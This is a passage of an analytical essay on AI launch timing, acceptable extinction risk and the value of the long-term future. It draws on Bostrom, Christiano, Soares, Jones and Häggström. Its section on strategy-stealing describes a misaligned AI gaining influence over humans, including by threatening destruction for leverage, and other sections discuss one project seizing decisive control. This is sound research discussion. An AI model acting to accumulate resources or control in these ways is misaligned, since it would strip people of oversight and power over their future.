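Forethought also asks readers to imagine choosing between ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives and three days of the best experience possible followed by almost ten years that are neutral overall. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who thinks the best possible experience is more than 1,200 times better than their own best should take the three days. Forethought finds the ten years intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse. But people didn't evolve to be happy, so other kinds of minds might be capable of much greater joy than any human has felt.

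Forethought holds that nobody should be confident either way. This uncertainty makes a large difference for the long-future researcher. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that the others' plans vary by 0.0004 per unit, as before, or by 0.4. The average is about 0.2, so their plans matter about 200 times as much as his.

He could object that this calculation gives the best possible future the same value in both cases. If he instead gives something familiar, such as avoiding a stubbed toe, the same value in both cases, then the best future is worth far more if the extreme view is true, and that view can dominate his decision even if he thinks it unlikely. Forethought replies that the same reasoning would favor a view a hundred times more extreme, then one more extreme than that, until the expected value of the best use had no limit.

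Some people think instead that value levels off. Forethought describes a future with a hundred billion very happy people living in freedom and peace, which it says is, on a common-sense view, fairly close to the best possible. Someone who agrees has less reason to worry about what happens to the rest of the universe, as long as nobody does anything terrible with it. It's hard to believe that the badness of suffering levels off in the same way, so other people's plans would matter to her mainly for the harm they might do.

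### Combining survival with what comes after

Most plans affect both the chance of survival and how good the future is if we survive. Forethought puts the two in one formula. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something about as bad, and let *K* be the average value of the future if we avoid it. An action that changes these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁ changes the expected value by

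(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first part is the benefit of making survival more likely, and the second is the benefit of making the surviving world better.

Bostrom once suggested, as a rule of thumb, that people who want to do the most good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. That would make sense if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless. Forethought gives a counterexample in which a world government would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but would permanently make civilisation 5% worse by reducing freedom and diversity. If the future without the world government is worth 1, removing the extinction risk adds 0.01 and the loss of freedom and diversity subtracts 0.05, so the world government does more harm than good.

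Forethought thinks that futures vary continuously in value mainly because different groups may divide up the universe. A group that held a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker because of the enormous distances between stars, so the first division might last indefinitely. If people who wanted the best use of resources held 30% of them, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, even if the other groups produced almost none. A plan that raised their share to 31% could then be worth a great deal, even if it didn't affect anyone's survival.

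Disturbingly, the formula gives someone with the long-future researcher's extreme numbers more reason to seek the other actors' resources than to reduce their risks. In the example of ten actors with a 2% risk each, the chance of survival would rise by 16.3 points if the other nine removed their risks. But by his standards the future would be worth only about 0.0011 even if his own plan succeeded, so the gain would be about 0.0002. Persuading the others to hand over 1% of their resources would be worth about 0.008 even if the risks remained, over forty times as much. Someone who thinks everyone else's future is almost worthless has little reason to help protect it, which gives the others good reason not to trust him with dangerous technology.

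### Whether a small share stays small

The division model treats shares of influence as fixed. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano explains why they might stay roughly constant. Suppose an AI whose goals conflict with ours controls 1% of the world's resources and humans the other 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group will end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans will keep 99%.

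This works only if each group can do whatever the AI does. If the AI invests in factories, for example, a group of humans can do the same and keep the profits. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible" influence, meaning influence that people can decide how to use later, once they know what they want.

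Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to start from. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and several of them would let a small actor end up with far more than its share:

- If nobody can build a powerful AI with the goals they choose, the only people who can fully benefit from one are those who happen to like the goals it ends up with. Christiano considers this the most important failure.
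- One percent of the population could threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of everything, and the other 99% can't copy a threat to destroy what they want to keep.
- A simple ideology may be easier to spread than a complicated set of values.
- An AI might spend all its resources on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI could then get about 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

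Besides copying, a majority can tax savers to offset the last advantage, or stop a minority from doing something dangerous. Christiano also thought reckless actors were a fairly small problem, because it seemed much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident, though he said he could easily be wrong. People who believe an AI laboratory could kill everyone by mistake will disagree with him.

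In the comments, Wei Dai raised the different problem that humans may not use their influence well even if they keep their share of it. If people would care far more about the long-term future after thinking it through, then an AI that already cares about it gets a head start, and Dai thought this alone could lose much of the universe's potential value. Christiano replied that he also worried that people might not understand or care about the long-term future, and that AI might give them new ways to ruin it. Another commenter, who worried about scenarios in which people fail to control their AI systems and deploy them anyway, asked how humans would come to hold 99% in the first place.

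### When one project gains control

A project could also start with a small share of influence and end up with nearly all of it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The project would have to decide what principles its AI should follow, and the obvious arrangement would give its governing board the final say. If the AI quickly led to superintelligence and other actors didn't move quickly to check the project, the project could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world completely. A dozen board members might then have more influence than everyone else alive.

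A country might manage something similar just by growing faster, as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But AI could let countries turn output into more workers, which produce more output, and so on. In the simplest version, each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and its output at time *t* is

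*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%, and they don't trade. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold it has 86% of the total, and by the time it has grown a hundredfold it has 98%.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade with each other grow as a unit. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries formed a single trading bloc, that bloc would outgrow it. A country would need more than half of world output to pull away, although Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past that point. Other countries could also copy the leader's technology, and preventing that would take a large, coordinated effort. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Could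 one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that copying might not keep up, because spying and leaks happen at human speed while the leader could be advancing a hundred times faster than normal. Forethought thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, but still finds it "strikingly plausible".

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) ran thousands of simulations of a leader and a follower under different assumptions. Some early leads faded as technology spread, while others grew until the follower could no longer compete, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. A leader could also pull ahead by learning from wider use of its systems or by investing its profits in more hardware. The follower was much more likely to change the outcome if it acted while the gap was small. Sytsma assumed that the AI can fully replace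 human workers and stays under control, so the results don't show how likely either outcome is in reality.

Even a small chance of decisive control can make an actor's plan important. For someone with linear values, a 5% chance of controlling everything is worth as much as certain control of 5%. A laboratory that has 0.1% of the world's resources and a 5% chance of decisive control therefore counts as having a share of about 5%. Its plan would outweigh the other actors' plans if theirs varied by less than about 0.05 per unit. That condition is much easier to meet than the threshold of 0.001 implied by its resources alone.

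The shared-risk model probably fits the period when a few companies and governments are building the most dangerous systems. If they avoid catastrophe and influence stays spread out, the division model fits the period after that. If one project gains decisive control, its share is close to 100% and its plan outweighs all the others under almost anyone's values. Everyone else's plans matter most before that happens, while they can still affect who gets control and on what terms.

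### Whether someone who could decide the outcome should

*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, argues that people in this position should avoid imposing their own values. Soares would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the transition to AGI. Since none exists, he expects a small group will have to step in to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the group should first make sure that nobody can destroy the world with AI, and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. In his view, it would be as tragic for any modern society to fix its morals in place as it would have been for the ancient Romans.

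Soares is optimistic that a group able to do the first part would also do the second, because most people would be worse off by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, and the group could take its time once the emergency was over. He also observes that the alignment researchers he knows are already looking for ways to avoid deciding the future themselves. That is weak evidence about the people who will be in charge, who may be executives or politicians. Forethought's example of an immortal dictator is less reassuring, since he might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid any argument that could change his mind.

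A commenter replied that no neutral procedure exists. People who thought about their values for a long time could reach very different conclusions depending on where they started and how they reasoned. Choosing a method for combining everyone's considered views is also a moral choice, so somebody's values will shape the future. The commenter was comfortable with this and wanted an AI that tries to help all people, but objected to presenting the plan as neutral.

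Another participant defended Soares by pointing out that human brains are very similar and that moral views have already converged a good deal. He expected people to agree much more about whether slavery is wrong than about ice cream flavours, where each person can have what they like. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* is more doubtful about convergence. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters have to decide which kind of experience is best, and if there are no objective moral truths, there is little reason to expect different ways of reflecting to give the same answer. The paper suggests that trade and compromise between people with different values might be enough without convergence.

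Soares's advice survives the commenter's correct objection that every procedure favors some values, because procedures differ greatly in how much they favor the people who choose them. A laboratory that gives the whole world a say favors its own values less than one that obeys its founder. A utilitarian founder who is certain of his values would still see giving the world a say as a great sacrifice, for the same reason that Kosoy's compromise disappointed Dai, but he would also have to be certain that he hadn't made the kind of mistake the Romans did.

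### When two actors each make all the difference

Suppose that the AI transition will go well only if a leading laboratory and its government both follow their safety plans, and that success has a value of 100 units. If either drops its plan, all 100 units are lost. The counterfactual effect of an actor's plan is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Each plan here has a counterfactual effect of 100 units, so the two effects add up to 200, even though only 100 units can be gained.

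People who say their plan matters more than everyone else's combined often mean that more than half of what is at stake depends on it. In this sense, the claim is true of both the laboratory's plan and the government's. But compared directly with each other, the two plans matter equally, because removing either one loses everything.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit among the actors so that their shares add up to the total value produced. Each actor's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every order in which the actors could join one at a time. If the laboratory joins first, it adds nothing, because success also requires the government, and if it joins second, it adds 100. Its average is 50, and so is the government's.

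The opposite problem arises when no single actor is necessary. In the example with ten laboratories and a shared flaw, each laboratory can truthfully say that stopping alone would make no difference. Yet if all ten stopped, the chance of survival would rise by 20 percentage points. Each laboratory's Shapley value is 2 percentage points, so the ten can't all avoid responsibility by citing what the others are doing.

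Counterfactual effects are the right guide to a single decision once the other actors' choices are settled. Shapley values are more useful when several actors are deciding together, or when people want to share out credit or blame afterwards. Suppose the laboratory and the government would each have to spend 60 to carry out their plans. Each might decide that spending 60 to gain 100 is worthwhile, and together they would spend 120 for something worth 100. They could avoid this mistake by using Shapley values, which give each of them a credit of only 50 for the 60 it would spend. But if the government has already spent its 60 and can't get it back, the laboratory should go ahead, because refusing would save 60 and lose 100.

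The division also depends on who counts as an actor. If the plan also needs a chip manufacturer, each of the three gets 33 instead of 50, although the laboratory is doing the same thing as before and its counterfactual effect is still 100. A company can therefore cite its counterfactual effect to look important, or count more actors to avoid blame.

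## Acceptable risk when only existing people count

An actor whose decision could determine what happens to everyone has to judge how much risk is acceptable. The present-focused researcher counts only people who already exist, so she compares their risk of dying in a catastrophe at launch with their risk of dying from disease and old age while they wait for a safer launch.

Bostrom likens developing superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. The operation might kill the patient today, but if it works he gains many years, and without it he will probably die within months. Some critics of AI development compare it with Russian roulette instead, but a person who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone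 alive today will also die if nobody builds it.

### Launching now or never

Suppose the only choice is between launching immediately and never launching. Let *L*₀ be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, *L*₁ the number they have if a launch succeeds, and *x* the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching gives people more years on average if

(1 − *x*) × *L*₁ > *L*₀, which means *x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁.

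This is where the 97% limit comes from, since 1 − 40/1,400 is about 0.97.

Bostrom gets the 40 by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The result is slightly low, because people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73. The 1,400 comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05% to 0.08% a year. At a constant 0.07%, the average person would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. He considers this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

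The limit is much lower if superintelligence doesn't stop ageing and adds only twenty years:

| Life after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, as good as now | 97.1% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 98.6% |
| 60 years, as good as now | 33.3% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 66.7% |

The rule also treats a failed launch as the loss of everyone's remaining years and nothing worse. Several commenters on the forum version of the paper thought permanent servitude under whoever controlled the AI was a serious possibility. If a failed launch were on average as bad as a successful one is good, the limit would fall from 97% to 49%. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, might leave some people alive. The tolerable chance of misalignment would then be higher than that of extinction.

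### When waiting makes a launch safer

A real actor can also launch later. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year until the launch, which corresponds to an average remaining lifespan of 40 years. Safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Someone who launches now has a 50% chance of reaching the long life. If she waits a year, she has a 97.5% chance of living to see the launch and a 55% chance that it works, for a combined chance of about 54%, so she should wait. If the risk were already 10%, waiting another year would lower her chance from 90% to about 89%, so she should launch.

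The best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. (If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so a 10% fall gives 0.105.) For a 10% yearly fall the limit is about 19%. The option of waiting has brought it down from 97%, with the same values and the same forecast of what success would bring.

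These are some of the delays Bostrom calculates:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

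The longest delays make sense when the starting risk is high and safety research is slow but still worth waiting for. If progress is very slow, waiting is pointless, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary.

In the two researchers' example, the risk falls from 50% today to 1% in seventy years, or about 5.4% a year at a steady rate. The present-focused researcher should wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 30%. That gives the average living person about 788 years, compared with 700 for a launch today and 274 for a launch in seventy years. So by her own values, she shouldn't launch today, though her wait is much shorter than her colleague's seventy years.

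Her answer barely depends on the exact figure of 1,400 years. If success gave people a million years, she would launch only about six months sooner, but if it gave them just 60, she would wait about 28 years. She would also wait much longer if new drugs let people expect 200 more years without superintelligence. The best delay would then rise from nine years to about 35, because few people would die while they waited.

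Some readers complained that Bostrom had neglected these alternatives, including cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. He replied that progress in either would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, but that research on ageing has been slow and almost nobody signs up for cryonics. He does work out in his paper what happens if death rates plummet, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

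### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

A person who cares less about the distant future has less to gain from a very long life. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, 40 expected years are worth about 18 of today's years, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The now-or-never limit therefore drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom then supposes that life after a successful launch will be twice as good, which raises the limit to 72%.

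His third change makes each extra year count for less than the one before. He points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. He models this by raising the total to a power. His main case uses about 0.74, which is typical of studies of how people value length of life. Twice as many years are then worth only 1.67 times as much, so someone with these values would refuse the coin flip.

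With a yearly fall in risk of 10%, the three changes, added one after another, give these delays:

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts the same | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life also twice as good afterwards | launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
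| Extra years also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Even an infinitely good life afterwards wouldn't justify launching however high the risk. With the 3% discount and risk falling by 10% a year, waiting would still be best whenever the risk was above 34%, because a better life afterwards also makes it more important to survive to enjoy it.

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait. For a 50% starting risk, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life stays as good as it is now. If life becomes twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

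The power of 0.74 is the weakest of these inputs. Applied to plain years, it makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the now-or-never limit is still 93%. But nobody has lived for 1,400 years, and a power that fits choices between ordinary lifespans may not fit choices about one that long. Someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40 shouldn't accept a risk above 50%, even if the alternative is never to launch.

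### Why a late pause can be better than an early one

So far we have assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He expects progress to slow again after the easiest problems are solved.

In one of his scenarios, the risk is 50% today, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. When AGI arrives, the risk is about 30%. It then falls at 70% a year for three and a half months and at 25% a year for the following year, to about 15%. After that, it falls at 10% a year again. The best pause is 1.3 years, the same length as the period of faster progress.

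It can also be worth reaching AGI sooner to start this period earlier. If the risk in the same scenario is 20% today, the best pause is less than four months, and the launch comes a little over five years from now. If the developer could have AGI immediately, it would do better to pause for 1.3 years and then launch. People would get the benefits four years earlier, at a launch risk of about 10% instead of 8%. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this policy of reaching AGI quickly and then taking more time before launch.

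This case for speed depends on invented rates of progress. If access to the real system didn't help safety researchers much, there would be little reason to hurry. The months around AGI's arrival could also be unusually dangerous, for example because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons or because governments fight over who leads in AI. If this doubled the death rate, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 80% would fall from 3 years to 1.3 years.

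Bostrom also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the system is but developers can test it. In his model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so the tests can pick out a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, because good results let the developer go ahead sooner. Testing helps only if the people in charge will delay after a bad result.

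Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, partly because real pauses can backfire. A ban might move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or it might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and a developer can't pause for long if a more risk-tolerant rival will launch anyway.

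### Trading survival for higher living standards

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. Jones starts with consumption, the goods and services people use, whereas Bostrom counts mainly years of life. In Jones's simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. The society decides when to switch the AI off and then keeps the living standards it has reached.

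Suppose people at first value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is then as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption. The AI adds 10% to their consumption, so they should run it. As they grow richer, their lives become more valuable compared with extra consumption, and they should stop when they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption.

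How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure it with a number, often written γ:

- If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. A year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* times a year's consumption, where *c* is consumption compared with today's. This reaches ten when people are about 55 times richer, after 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction has reached 33%.
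- If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. A year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 times a year's consumption, which reaches ten when people are only 57% richer. They should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%.

If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of at most 14%, because people already have six-sevenths of the well-being that consumption can ever give them.

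Jones finds that people should tolerate much more total risk if the AI also lowers death rates. Rich people may have little use for more consumption but still want more years of life. Suppose the AI halves a death rate of 1% a year and adds nothing to consumption. With future years discounted at 1%, the value of a person's expected life rises from 50 of today's years to about 67, and the now-or-never limit is 25%.

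Jones's planner maximises welfare in general, and Bostrom classes most earlier work of this kind as impersonal. The comparison is still useful to someone who counts only existing people. If she thinks AI will mainly make them richer, she should be far more cautious than if she expects it to stop them ageing.

### Age and the worst off

Two people of different ages who each want only a long life for themselves can still disagree about when to launch. Suppose a 55-year-old man has 25 years left on average and a 20-year-old woman has 60. If the choice is now or never, he should accept a risk of up to 98% and she should accept slightly less, up to 96%. If they can wait while the risk falls from 50% at the researchers' rate of 5.4% a year, he should launch after about three and a half years, when the risk is 41%, and she should wait almost fifteen years, until it is 22%.

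These figures probably understate the gap, because the model gives each person a constant death rate. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch, so waiting a year adds almost nothing to her risk of dying. Her reasons to hurry come later, as her death rate rises with age.

People also care about their families. An old man may want a later launch for his grandchildren, and a young woman may want an earlier one for her parents. Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out.

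Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the poor and miserable have less to lose and more to gain, and the old and sick may not live to see a safer launch. He gives no figures for how much earlier.

The argument also depends on who is badly off. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. To argue that past years shouldn't count against someone, Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because the child has lived fewer years.

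Someone who thinks that about seventy years is a full life, and that more adds little, would want a much later launch, because an early catastrophe could deprive the young of years of life and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom suspects that people who hold this view are confusing old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that the very old value staying alive, but it doesn't show how much they would value a thousandth year.

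### What existing people want

Even if only existing people count, more may matter than the length and quality of their lives. One critic on the forum pointed out that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes. He repeated that concern for children and concern for parents have opposite implications, and said that AI might help people understand the world better. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

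That last reply is weak. If a woman alive today wants humanity to continue after her death, a view that gives weight to existing people's wishes has to count that wish. Bostrom can leave it out only by measuring people's interests in healthy years. Another critic suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but lived out their lives happily. He expected nearly all of them to call it a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to benefiting existing citizens than to benefiting every possible future person equally. That is probably true, but a government could give future people much less weight than its citizens and still refuse to risk human extinction.

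### A shared gamble or a sacrifice

Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of people who die at the launch. A reader noticed that the rule then gives the same score to two very different deals, because the average number of years is the same in both. In the first, everyone faces a 97% chance of dying and a 3% chance of a very long life. In the second, the launch is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% very long lives, which is plainly mass killing for the benefit of the survivors.

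Bostrom replied that he had never meant the simple rule to show that a 97% risk was acceptable, and that his later models include other considerations. He added that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Such a person can reject the sacrifice but accept the gamble, because in the gamble everyone has the same prospects and shares the same fate.

The reader answered that the problem also applies to the later models, in which the best launch can still carry a risk of around 30%. He also thought the gamble was worse in one way, because the survivors of the sacrifice could have children and rebuild, whereas losing the gamble would leave nobody alive. This objection doesn't matter to someone who gives future people no weight, but it shows how much she has to ignore. If she finds the gamble at least as bad as the sacrifice, she probably cares about more than how many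 years existing people live.

### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people who would be taking the risk. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would call the question crazy rather than name even 1%. If advocates of an early launch reply that people don't know their own interests, Häggström calls that a kind of paternalism he can't support. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, since that would amount to a ban.

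Häggström was 58 when he wrote this, about the age at which pure self-interest would favour an early launch. He is guessing about ordinary people, without survey evidence. The 95% he mentions comes from the extreme case in which safety research never makes a launch safer and people value distant years as much as near ones. But his point about consent doesn't depend on the guess or the 95%. The surgery comparison is persuasive partly because the patient can say no, but someone who would rather keep her 40 years can't opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

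A critic on the forum similarly complained that the paper puts a planner in charge of the patient's decision. Bostrom replied that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that are far from ideal, so he thinks it is useful to know which way to push. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a laboratory the right to act on the answer.

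### Leaving out future people

Bostrom told his critics that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory has some votes. Philosophers often work out what follows from a theory they don't fully accept, and Bostrom took the impersonal view in earlier papers such as *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

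Häggström thinks the disclaimer lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion while still spreading it. He also thinks a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish first when time may be short. Some of the paper's wording supports his complaint. Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without adding that it is appropriate only if future people don't count.

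Another critic applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. By that reasoning, people with 30 years left should have accepted a one-in-forty chance of living 1,400 years, even if everyone would die in the other thirty-nine cases, because the gamble would have given them 35 years on average. If they had thought that way and found such a gamble, we would almost certainly not exist.

Even a little concern for future people would change the present-focused researcher's answer. Suppose she would let existing people lose a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the researchers' example, she could then wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be 15% instead of 30%. Existing people would still have about 709 years left on average, slightly more than if she launched today.

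## Acceptable risk when future people count fully

The long-future researcher counts both the eight billion people a catastrophe at launch would kill and the future people who would never exist because of it, so the risk he should accept depends on how many people could live in the future.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives a rough estimate of how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10^13 stars, so if each could support ten billion biological humans, 10^23 people could live there at once. Computers powered by the stars might run about 10^38 simulated minds at a time. Even if we count only biological humans, every second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

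Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, despite the loss from delay. Suppose the settled period would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of ten million years would then lose 1% of its value, and so would a one-percentage-point rise in the chance that it never happens. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimated that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. According to a forum glossary entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand at all, though he coined it for the loss from delay.

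The argument doesn't require a utilitarian idea of a good life. Someone who values friendship, noble character or art can accept it, as long as they don't give a person's welfare less weight because many others are happy or because that person lives much later.

### A five-year wait under both views

Suppose launching a superintelligent system now carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, and waiting five years would cut the risk to 8%. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 3.7% of people alive today would die during the wait. As before, people live another 1,400 years on average after a successful launch, and *V* is the value of everything that could happen if humanity survives.

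| | Launch now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years for an existing person | 0.90 × 1,400 = 1,260 | 0.963 × 0.92 × 1,400 + 5 ≈ 1,245 |
| Expected value of the long future | 0.90*V* | 0.92*V* |

The extra 5 stands for the years people live during the wait. The present-focused researcher should launch now, because the average person would lose about 15 years of life by waiting. She should wait only if that would bring the risk below about 6.9%.

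Her colleague should wait. He gains 0.02*V* and loses five years out of a billion, so the gain is about four million times the loss.

### Why he shouldn't wait forever

The calculation so far leaves out other disasters. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy humanity during the wait, and a successful superintelligence might have prevented it. In the five-year example, launching now becomes the better choice for the long-future researcher if the risk of such disasters exceeds about 0.44% a year. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, or about 0.2% a year, including the risk from AI. At that rate, waiting is still the better choice.

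Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder that balances these two kinds of risk. If the launch risk falls at a steady rate *r*, and *h* is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches

*h* ÷ (*h* + *r*).

This is almost the same as the formula for existing people. The main difference is that *h* is the yearly risk to humanity instead of one person's yearly risk of dying, which Bostrom's model for existing people sets at 2.5%.

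In the researchers' original example, the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5.4% of its current level each year. The present-focused researcher should launch after nine years. If other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year, her colleague should wait about 60 years and launch at a risk of 1.8%. If they carry a risk of 1% a year, he should wait only 21 years and accept a launch risk of 15%.

After the 60-year wait, another year of research would cut the launch risk by only 0.1 percentage points, but the remaining risk would still be about eighteen times that amount. Someone could therefore keep a promise to wait until further delay is barely worthwhile and still launch before it is safe.

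Delay can also change who controls the technology. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more if advanced AI arrives on a medium timeline than on a short one, and 55–90% more than on a long one. A short timeline makes an extreme concentration of power more likely, and a long one gives authoritarian governments more influence. These judgments are speculative, but if they are even roughly right, timing could matter more than a two-percentage-point change in extinction risk.

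### A small weight on a very large future

Let *w* be the weight someone gives to a year of a possible future person's life, when a year of an existing person's life counts as 1. The present-focused researcher sets *w* at 0, her colleague sets it at 1, and many people would put it somewhere in between.

In the five-year example, waiting costs existing people about 120 billion years of life in total. It also makes it two percentage points more likely that future people will exist at all. Waiting is therefore better if

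*w* × 0.02 × (total years of future life) > 120 billion.

| Future if humanity survives | Total years of life | Waiting wins if *w* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people for 10,000 years | 10^14 | 6% |
| Ten billion people for a million years | 10^16 | 0.06% |
| 10^23 people for a billion years | 10^32 | 0.000000000000000006% |

If humanity might settle the supercluster, someone who values a future stranger a billionth as much as a living one will make the same choice as the long-future researcher.

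Some people find this absurd. Someone who sets *w* at one in a thousand thinks she cares overwhelmingly about people alive today. But on the figures in the last row, she should give up the long lives of all eight billion of them to lower the risk of extinction by about one part in ten thousand trillion. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny chance of an enormous gain settles a decision. In a forum discussion about delaying AI, one participant preferred a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe to a 10% chance of controlling 90% of it, though the second option is worth about nine times as much to someone with linear values.

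The obvious defence is that numbers should matter. A person who cares only a little about each stranger can reasonably care a lot about a billion of them. Anyone who wants to avoid the fanatical conclusion has to let each extra life count for less as the total grows, limit how much present people must give up for future people, or stop going by expected value when the probabilities are tiny.

### If every century is dangerous

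Someone who accepts the arithmetic can still question how large the future will be. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad asks what surviving this century is worth if the next one is just as dangerous.

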